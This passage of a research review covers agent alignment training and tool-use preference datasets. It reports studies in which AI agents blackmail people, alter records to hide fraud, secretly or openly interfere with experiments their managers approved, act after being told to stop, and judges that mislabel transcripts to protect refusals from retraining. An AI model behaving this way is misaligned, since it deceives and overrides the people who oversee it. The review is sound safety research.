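| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | – | The user | 19% |

The 1% figure for difficult advice is derived from the researchers' statement that the final rewrite reduced the rate by a factor of 19, although they report a reduction to zero in their introduction. The model trained on this advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the broader assessment.

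In the final step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation together with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step, the rate was 19% (last row of the table), barely lower than with no additional data. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore had to include well-reasoned answers to change the model's actions.

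### Tools that the model never needed

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the chat environments that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning on harmlessness. In most of these, a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into accepting one, and the system prompt is short or missing. The researchers added descriptions of available tools and longer, more varied system prompts, but kept the user's messages the same. The tools were not useful for the request, and every conversation included a human user.

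When the researchers mixed these environments with the ordinary ones, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypot tests, a gain they describe as small but significant. Because they added the tools and the new system prompts together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The result is still useful to developers, because adding tool descriptions to existing prompts takes far less work than collecting judgements of long agent runs.

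### Why chat could fill a gap in agentic data

Kutasov and colleagues blame the lack of agentic data, yet their most efficient remedy contained no actions by an agent.

One possible explanation is that the old chat data lacked the right subject matter as well as tool calls. Most of the harmlessness environments opened with a harmful request, but nobody in the blackmail scenario asks for blackmail, so the model has to notice for itself that a useful step would be wrong. The difficult advice also concerns tempting shortcuts and people's right to oversee decisions, so it resembles the tests in substance though not in form. It adds judgements about the relevant kind of situation, but not examples of the behaviour itself.

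The advice also consists of demonstrations rather than comparisons, and the answers include explicit reasons. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards, so demonstrations may not be essential. But their main results don't show that ordinary comparisons of chat replies would have the same effect, and the reward model's failure to select good transcripts is a reason for caution.

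It's also unclear how far the method extends beyond ethics. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may still delete the wrong folder because it misread a request. Advice about checking before deleting might prevent some of these mistakes, but the three honeypots don't test for them. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards if the training environments encourage it.

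### What frontier agents still did in summer 2026

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 did so partly because Anthropic had trained it on similar honeypots. Some models may also recognise the scenario as a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signals of this recognition.

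Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in simulations with models from six developers. In one scenario, the founder of a company that is closing down asks an agent working on a laptop to write to investors and tidy up the accounts, which contain a suspicious payment to himself. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model and counted the runs in which the agent altered company records in a way that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

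Some agents made the opposite mistake. In one run, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop, although he had told it to stop taking actions. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should have declined to help further, because an agent that is wrong about its user's guilt could do serious damage.

In another scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly without permission in 13 runs, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11. Anthropic had used its new training methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. The methods may well have made Claude more honest, but they did not reliably teach it to leave such decisions to people.

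Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against a few models, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. A low rate may only mean that the researchers hadn't found that model's weakness.

One of their experiments also matters for preference labels, because it tested models as judges. The judge read a transcript in which another model refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, then had to label that model compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was "non-compliant". One version of the prompt included a warning that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse in this way. With that warning, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the warning was about the "compliant" label instead, the error rate was 16.7%.

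With a stricter definition of compliance, the error rate in the first version fell to 6.7%, mainly because the judge usually refused to give a label. The transcripts concerned the welfare of AI systems and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand, so GPT-5.5's lower rate of 11.1% doesn't show that it would be more reliable on other subjects. The judge also classified one transcript at a time rather than comparing two. Even so, a developer who uses AI judges to label agent runs should check whether the labels change with the information the judge has about the labels' purpose.

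### Refusing in words and making the call anyway

Earlier tests found that browser agents attempted many harmful tasks that the underlying models refused in chat. Two later studies from outside the large laboratories measured more directly whether refusals in text carry over to tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether a model could refuse a request and carry it out in the same run.

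One study tested six models in simulated jobs in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each job came with four or five mock tools, some of which gave access to sensitive data. In most of the test scenarios, the user tried to talk the model out of its restrictions, for instance by asking it to play a character who ignores them. In others, the user simply made an improper request. One program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, and another looked for a refusal in the model's final message.

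The researchers tested three system prompts. The first was neutral and told the model to use its tools to help the user. The second added an instruction to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. The third encouraged the model to call tools freely. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 contained requests that the model should have refused. The rest contained legitimate requests, which the researchers used to check for false alarms.

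The first three columns of figures show how often each model avoided every forbidden call. The last column shows how often each model refused in words but made a forbidden call despite the safety instructions.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety instructions | No forbidden call, tools encouraged | Refused but called, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
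| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

The last column adds up to 219 runs, about 5% of those with safety instructions. Such contradictions were much more common in some other conditions. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude's rate in that condition was 7.2%. GPT-5.2 also sometimes blacked out personal details in its message while passing the real ones to a tool.

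Some of the 219 cases are less troubling than others. The program counted a run as a refusal only if the final message, written after the tool calls had ended, refused the request and revealed none of the personal data planted in the test. The cases could therefore include an agent that opened a file, found that the contents were private and refused to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that opening the file was already a violation, because the tool's description had said that it contained sensitive data. That's reasonable for a patient's records, but an agent that stops after opening them has still done less harm than one that hands them over.

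Claude's good results also come largely from using tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11 to 24% of cases. DeepSeek oddly improved when encouraged to use tools, also because it made fewer calls of every kind. The researchers could not identify why it made fewer calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that a model may choose its tool calls through a process partly separate from the one that produces its text, and that RLHF doesn't fully reach this process because it has mostly trained models on text. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis. It fits the runs in which words and actions diverge. It fits less well with the effect of the safety instructions, which raised GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls from 31% to 73%. Instructions in plain language clearly influenced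 which calls the model made, so the two processes can't be entirely separate.

### Requests that models refuse in chat

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how models behave with and without tools, using matched versions of each request. In one version, the model can only reply. In another, it has tools for a job in finance, healthcare, education or law. A third version keeps the tools and puts more pressure on the model. The full set contains 2,304 prompts, including harmless requests, and a program checks the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions.

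The study took the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and counted how often the same model made an unsafe call for the matching version with tools. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 requests (75%) in chat, but made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289 once it had tools. Counting only the refused requests keeps a model's general willingness to refuse from distorting the result.

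| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call for a refused request | The same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Refusing often in chat did not make a model safe with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about the same share of requests, but Qwen's rate of unsafe calls was more than twice Llama's. Command R's rate was low partly because it called tools for only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

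Earlier research had found a signal in chat models' internal activity that helps control whether they refuse. Gupta and colleagues found that this signal was weaker with tools than without them in four of the five models, and that a weak signal predicted an unsafe call in all five (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring the signal to its level in chat stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13 to 34% in the other models. In those cases the model usually made no call rather than a safer one, so the signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how it acts.

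The matched requests differed in wording, though. The chat versions don't mention tools, while the versions with tools ask for specific ones by name. A refusal might have disappeared because of the new wording alone, as it sometimes does when a user rephrases a request in chat. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of having tools.

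Other work suggests that the tools themselves affect behavior. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu and Carroll (2026) tested two models with and without tools, using identical prompts and rules in 1,500 simulated financial transaction scenarios. Both models followed the rules perfectly in text but broke them in up to 85% of cases when given tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused fewer harmful requests when tools were available, even if the system prompt did not tell them to use any, and fewer still when they had to act.

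### Whether preference data caused the gap

These measurements don't show that preference data caused the gap, because the researchers tested finished models, which also differ in their pretraining, demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

Tool-use training is another possible cause. Ai2's tool-use demonstrations for Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, presumably consist mostly of ordinary tasks in which calling a tool is correct. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards the model for finishing them. A model could learn from this to make the call whenever a request mentions a suitable tool. In that case, more comparisons of actions might counteract the habit, but their absence would not have created it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that standard chat data may generalise less well now that developers are rapidly expanding reinforcement learning on other tasks.

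The gap also appears in models with different kinds of tuning. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web and measured how often they refused unsafe requests. By their account, developers had tuned Qwen2.5 with demonstrations and DPO, and Gemma 3 with demonstrations and RLHF. For Mistral 7B, they list neither DPO nor RLHF, only system prompts and self-reflection. On one test of harmful requests, web search lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 55% for Qwen, from 98% to 78% for Gemma and from 95% to 79% for Mistral.

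Yu and colleagues conclude that the weakness does not come from a specific training method. That seems right, though five models are too few to separate the effects of the training methods from those of the models' other differences. Their agents also still produced written answers, so the study measures how searching changes what a model will write, not whether it takes a forbidden action.

The most informative test of chat data's role would change the training and keep the model the same. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) come closest to this in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page and supplied the page's address with each request. The models fetched the page for 95 to 100% of harmless requests. For harmful requests, the rate ranged from 8% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, so most of the models clearly took the request's purpose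 into account. In a third of the cases where models fetched a page for a harmful request, they also refused in writing.

The researchers then trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without any examples of tool calls. In three combinations of model and training method, the trained models fetched fewer pages for harmful requests and still used the tool for harmless ones. Text-only safety training can therefore change how a model uses a tool. But the effect was partial and depended on the model, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

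Fewer calls did not always mean less harm, either. Before this training, Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page for a harmful request, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5% of the cases where it didn't fetch the page. Those runs would have been labeled good in a preference dataset that favored runs simply because the agent didn't call the tool.

The training examples were also written refusals, not comparisons, and fetching a page changes nothing in the outside world. A stricter test would tune two copies of the same model on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only text and the other including some pairs of actions, and then give both copies the same tools. Nawal and colleagues recommend that future safety training directly supervise the decision to call a tool, which requires data in which that decision is judged.

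## Preference data that does contain actions

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 compare tool calls or whole agent runs. People made few of the labels, since reading long runs is slow. Most labels come from a program that checks a call against a stored correct one, from an AI judge, or from a rule based on which model wrote each version.

A preference label covers only the part of an agent's run that is included in the two options being compared. If each option is a single tool call, annotators can compare the arguments, but not whether the agent later tells the truth about the result.

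### The next tool call

Pötzsch and colleagues describe TOUMAII, with 4,515,503 pairs, as the largest preference dataset for tool calls. They started from Toucan, a collection of about 1.5 million conversations in which models use working tools. Each pair starts from a point in one of these conversations where the assistant makes one or more tool calls. A small language model receives the conversation up to that point and the list of tools, then writes its own next message. If this differs from the original call, the original becomes the winner and the small model's attempt the loser, without any person or AI judge comparing the two.

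In one example, a user wants the latest price of Bitcoin for a financial report. The reference call passes "bitcoin" and "usd" to a price tool, while the small model's call passes "bitcoin" and "USD".

A program scores each call from 0 to 1 on its format and on how well its function names and arguments match the reference. The reference always gets 1.0, and the call with "USD" gets 0.79. Pötzsch and colleagues point out that a case-sensitive tool would reject the capital letters. But the score measures agreement with the reference, so it doesn't show whether this tool would have accepted "USD".

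Another conversation shows that a call can agree with the reference and still fail. A user asks for a weather forecast for Lisbon, and the reference call requests "Lisbon". The tool returns an error message in Portuguese saying that the city was not found, so the next reference call requests "Lisboa". The first reference call still scores 1.0, because the score measures agreement with the reference. At the next turn the small model requests "Lisbon" again and scores 0.79, the same as for the difference in capitals in "USD", though ignoring an error message seems a much worse fault.

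A third pair reverses a label from the chat data. A user planning a trip to Tokyo needs average temperatures, and the small model replies that it has no access to weather data. Anthropic's crowdworkers would have been right to reward this reply from a model without tools, because it would have been honest. Here the reply loses with a score of 0 because the list of tools includes one for the weather.

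The researchers discarded more than half of their 9.6 million candidate pairs. One rule removed any pair whose reference call contains a text longer than 30 words, because a program can't determine whether two long texts mean the same thing. Calls that send an email or write a document are therefore probably rare in TOUMAII, although their effects can be hard to undo.

To test the data, the researchers tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on batches of up to 50,000 pairs. They did the same with older data that Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) released with *ToolRM*. The table shows average results over four batches from each dataset on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use.

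| Measure | Before tuning | *ToolRM* data | TOUMAII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 37.8% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| Calls to tools that users contributed | 76.5% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Tasks over several turns | 23.0% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Tasks that require memory | 33.6% | 28.3% | 34.7% |
| Making no call when no tool fits | 76.0% | 77.0% | 67.5% |

On most measures, tuning on TOUMAII gave better results than tuning on the older data, but the model scored best overall before either kind of tuning. The training also combined DPO with imitation of the winning calls in equal parts, so the results don't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

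The last row shows the harm caused by a gap in coverage. Every preferred response in TOUMAII contains a tool call, so a message without one can only be the rejected response. After training on these pairs, the model was more likely to call a tool when it should have called none. Pötzsch and colleagues attribute this to the lack of examples in which no tool fits.

### Two datasets from papers about ToolRM

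Agarwal and colleagues at IBM had included such examples. Of their 180,000 training examples, 10,000 concern requests that the model can't fulfil with the information or tools it has. They too used models' mistakes as the losers, after first replacing the names of functions and parameters with random strings so that the models couldn't just repeat calls from their training data.

Agarwal and colleagues' reward models work well for choosing among many attempts at a call. A model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 39.5% on five tests with one attempt per task. When it made 32 attempts and the largest reward model picked one, the average rose to 64.4%, slightly above a single attempt by a model with 32 billion parameters. But the same procedure lowered a stronger model's accuracy on multi-turn tasks from 67% to 62%, so recognising a correct call may not be enough for choosing well over a whole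 conversation.

They also published 1,500 pairs for testing reward models. The rejected call has a wrong argument value in 650 pairs and the wrong function in 403. Only 15 pairs (1%) involve a faulty output format, which is the easiest error to detect automatically.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, use the name ToolRM for a different family of models. They collected answers from five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored each call by the share of its arguments that match a reference. An answer with the wrong number of calls scores 0. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, so the preferred answer may be wrong, as when a call with three of four arguments right is preferred to a call with two right.

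The scoring program ignores capitalization when it compares words, so the calls with "usd" and "USD" would both score 1.0 and could not form a pair. A call that asked for the price of another coin in dollars would score 0.5, because one of its two arguments matches. Whether "USD" counts as a mistake therefore depends on how the program compares words, much as the rating of a short answer depends on the annotator's instructions.

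The 30,000 pairs are used to train a judge that writes a critique of both answers and then picks one. Li and colleagues tested it on 2,983 other pairs, showing each pair in both orders and counting a judgement only if it was right both times. Guessing would be right in 25% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet was right in 64%. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved from 58% to 72% after training on the 30,000 pairs. On multi-turn tasks, Claude was right in only 41% of cases and the trained Qwen model in 52%.

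### Whether to call, ask or decline

A model can learn when not to call a tool only from pairs in which the rejected response calls one. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) built 16,794 pairs of dialogues covering this decision, without using human labels.

Suppose a user writes, "Book a table for four at Luigi's tomorrow at seven." The booking tool needs a restaurant, party size, date and time, and the request contains all of them, so the assistant should call the tool. If the user leaves out the time, the assistant should ask for it. If the assistant has no booking tool, it should decline.

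The researchers made these variants automatically. They took dialogues with complete requests from an existing collection, had ChatGPT remove details and add the missing questions and answers, and then made further versions by deleting the necessary tool from the list. They paired the right course of action for each request with a wrong one:

| Request | Better dialogue | Worse dialogue | Pairs |
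|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Calls the tool | Asks needless questions first | 5,181 |
| Complete | Calls the tool | Declines | 2,652 |
| Details missing | Asks for all of them, then calls | Makes up some or all of the details | 5,181 |
| Details missing | Asks for all of them, then calls | Declines | 2,651 |
| No suitable tool | Declines | Calls a tool anyway | 1,129 |

In these pairs, the rejected response asks too much exactly as often as it asks too little. A model can't lower its loss by always asking or never asking, so it has to learn to tell from the request whether to ask. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, direct advice is preferred to a clarifying question on average.

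The two dialogues in a pair usually differ in length, which causes a problem because ordinary DPO adds up the log-probability ratios of everything the assistant writes. Suppose tuning has raised the log ratio of every assistant turn by 1. A four-turn dialogue then gets a total of 4 and a two-turn dialogue gets 2, although the model has learned nothing about which is better. When details are missing, the better dialogue is nearly always longer, so the model seems to have solved the task already. When no tool fits, the better dialogue is shorter and starts with a lower total.

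Jung and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the turns:

score = β × (w₁ × log ratio of turn 1 + w₂ × log ratio of turn 2 + …)

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for earlier turns. In the example, both dialogues now get the same score. The loss is

−log sigmoid(score of the better dialogue − score of the worse one − ρ)

where ρ is a fixed margin that makes the model widen the gap further.

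Jung and colleagues report that the method improved a version of Llama 3 by 44% at collecting missing details and by 9.6% at declining. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to imitate only the better dialogues. It also became better at asking and declining, but its score for making correct calls fell by 45%. DPO on the pairs avoided that drop, even without the weights and the margin. Imitation alone seems to have taught the model to ask questions, but not to recognize when they are unnecessary.

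However, the assistant in these dialogues asks for missing details, not for permission. If a user writes, "Delete everything in Downloads," the request includes the one detail a deletion tool needs. Under the rule for complete requests, an assistant that deletes the files at once ranks above one that first asks whether the user is sure.

### A decision inside a long run

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) judge individual decisions within a research agent's runs instead of giving each run one label. Their employer, Thomson Reuters, tuned two open Qwen models for work in law, tax and journalism.

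Human experts wrote research questions, and the developers recorded complete runs of an agent that tried to answer them. In each run, the agent plans the research once or twice, decides about 17 times whether and how to search, condenses the documents it finds, and writes one report. The developers then returned to a recorded step and had several models redo it from the same history.

In one example, the agent has to find statements by Nordic leaders about the future of the Arctic Council. It can search Reuters articles but has not yet retrieved anything. The losing version is an immediate answer that quotes the Norwegian foreign minister and links to Reuters articles. The winning version contains three searches and no answer.

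A program chose the winner. Where the agent has to search next, a version that makes at least one search beats a version that answers without searching. The losing version's links are invented, because the agent had retrieved no documents. Every model the developers tried sometimes invented links this way, and a typical answer of this kind contained seven. The rule doesn't depend on the quality of the search, so even a useless query would beat the invented answer.

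Chen and colleagues had no reliable automatic measure of quality for planning and other search decisions. They paired a version from a model that usually does well on their research tests with one from a weaker model, and always marked the stronger model's version as preferred. As in Ai2's Dolci Think DPO, any habit of the stronger model can then be mistaken for a preference. The stronger model's plan may also be the worse one in some pairs.

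An AI judge chose the winners among summaries and reports by checking how many of their claims the retrieved documents support. In one pair, both summaries describe an English court document about people who help litigants who have no lawyer, and both correctly state that the document doesn't apply in Scotland. The losing summary also says that courts let these helpers speak only in "exceptional circumstances", a condition that isn't in the document. The losing summary scored 0.71 for factual support, and the winner scored 0.94. The developers dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.

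The tuned model earned higher rewards than before on held-out tasks, including research. But its training also included an earlier round of DPO on ordinary questions and answers, so the improvement can't be credited to the agent pairs alone. As in the tool-use comparisons for Llama 3, each step is judged before its outcome is known.

### Whole runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares complete runs. Its dataset, Plan-RewardBench, is mainly a test for reward models and AI judges, although developers could use the same procedure to make training data. It contains 1,171 pairs, with an average of about 11 turns per run.

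The tasks and tools come from Toucan, the source of TOUMAII. The researchers produced 70% of the runs by having different models attempt each task under different instructions. They made the rest by deliberately adding faults, such as dropping one of the user's conditions or repeating a failed call. In some cases they took a good run and changed only the assistant's text. Both runs in such a pair have the same tool calls and results, so the label can concern only what the assistant writes about them.

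Three AI judges scored each run from 1 to 5 under criteria for that type of task, and the researchers used the median. Another AI judge then compared the two runs directly, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it agreed with the scores. The table shows the four types of task. Human agreement is Cohen's kappa between two annotators, and the last column gives the best model's accuracy in the test, where guessing would give 50%.

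| Type of task | Pairs | Typical faults | Human agreement | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 51 | Helping, refusing too late, refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 85% |
| No suitable tool | 275 | Needless calls, claims about tools that the agent never used | 0.81 | 76% |
| Complex planning | 484 | Invented results, ignoring a change in the request | 0.71 | 69–85%, depending on difficulty |
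| Recovering from errors | 361 | Repeating a failed call, giving up early | 0.75 | 75% |

The two annotators checked 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other was good, which suggests that the criteria are clear, but it doesn't show how often they agreed with the AI judges that made the labels.

Wang and colleagues found that weak judges often favour a run that completes the original plan, even after the user has changed it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete files older than one year, then changes the limit to two years while the assistant is still listing them. Run A lists the files again and deletes only those older than two years. Run B deletes everything on the first list and reports success. A judge should prefer run A, because run B deleted files the user had decided to keep.

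No judge did well on everything. Qwen-Plus had the best average, 70%, but scored only 56% on harmful requests, where GPT-5 scored 85%. On pairs with more than about 32,000 tokens of input, several judges did worse than guessing. Newer models may well do better, but developers who used judges like these to label agent runs will have passed the judges' errors on to the models they tuned.

Some of the errors are systematic. Judges often rewarded unnecessary tool calls, as though more activity meant more help. They also tended to overlook a harmful action at the end of a long run if everything before it had gone well. An agent trained on such labels could learn that good work early in a task makes up for a later violation.

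### Comparisons by people

People have compared agents' work in several smaller projects, but they often judged only the finished product. For *GAMEGO* (2026), reviewers played pairs of computer games that AI agents had built, then chose the better game or called a tie. Each pair received six judgements, and two reviewers agreed 82 to 85% of the time on average. That is higher than the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors, perhaps because a broken game is easier to recognise than a slightly worse paragraph. But the reviewers couldn't tell from playing a game whether the agent had deleted something while building it.

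*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) asked 17 students and researchers to choose between final reports from different research agents, and also let them mark individual steps as good. It ranked the agents by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes on reports, and used the votes on steps to calculate a separate approval rate for each agent.

*RideWay* has 400 votes on pairs, and most pairs have only one vote. Its annotators looked for avoidable detours in successful runs. Two annotators both labelled 23 of the pairs that differ only in tool use, and they agreed only moderately. Evidently, people can disagree about which calls were needed even when the question is this narrow.

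Judgements about a single decision are easier to collect. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people decided whether an agent should answer directly or call a tool first, given how much time had passed. For example, the agent may be able to reuse a share price from a minute ago, but probably not one from last week. The annotators could express a firm or slight preference for either option.

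The researchers collected judgements on 5,592 cases and kept the 3,016 in which people clearly favoured one option. Overall agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Agreement can be high even though the researchers dropped so many cases, because annotators can all lean the same way while still expressing doubt.

### What the labels cover

In the table, "yes" means that the labels depend directly on the quality. "Partly" means that they cover only some cases or use an indirect sign of it. "Permission" means the user's approval for an action, and "side effects" are changes the user didn't ask for.

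| Dataset | Format | Correct arguments | Task success | Planning | Permission | Side effects | Honest reporting | Who or what made the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOUMAII | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Comparison with a reference call |
| ToolRM, Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Comparison with a reference call |
| ToolRM, Li and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Comparison with a reference call |
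| DiaTool-DPO | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Rules for each type of request |
| Thomson | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | A program, an AI judge and the choice of model |
| Plan-RewardBench | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | AI judges, with some checks by people |
| *GAMEGO* | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | People, six per pair |
| *Deep Research Comparator* | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | 17 people |
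| *RideWay* | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | People, mostly one per pair |
| *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | People |

The columns for permission and side effects contain no "yes". Plan-RewardBench comes closest with its 51 pairs about harmful requests, but refusing to help with a crime is different from asking before deleting a user's files. The annotators for *AgentBoundary* rated the risk of completed tool calls, but they rated runs instead of choosing between them. Private data may fill some of the gap. Meta's and Apple's annotators, for example, saw the tool calls they judged and may have marked down reckless ones.

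Differences in dataset size increase the imbalance. TOUMAII alone has more than 4 million labels on format and arguments, whereas the human comparisons number in the hundreds or thousands. A developer who simply combined all these datasets would train mostly on labels for whether a call matches a reference.

Suppose the reference call on the laptop deletes files older than 365 days, and the small model's call deletes files older than 36 days. The label correctly favours the reference. But neither call is preceded by a question to the user, so the pair can't measure whether a model asks permission before deleting files.
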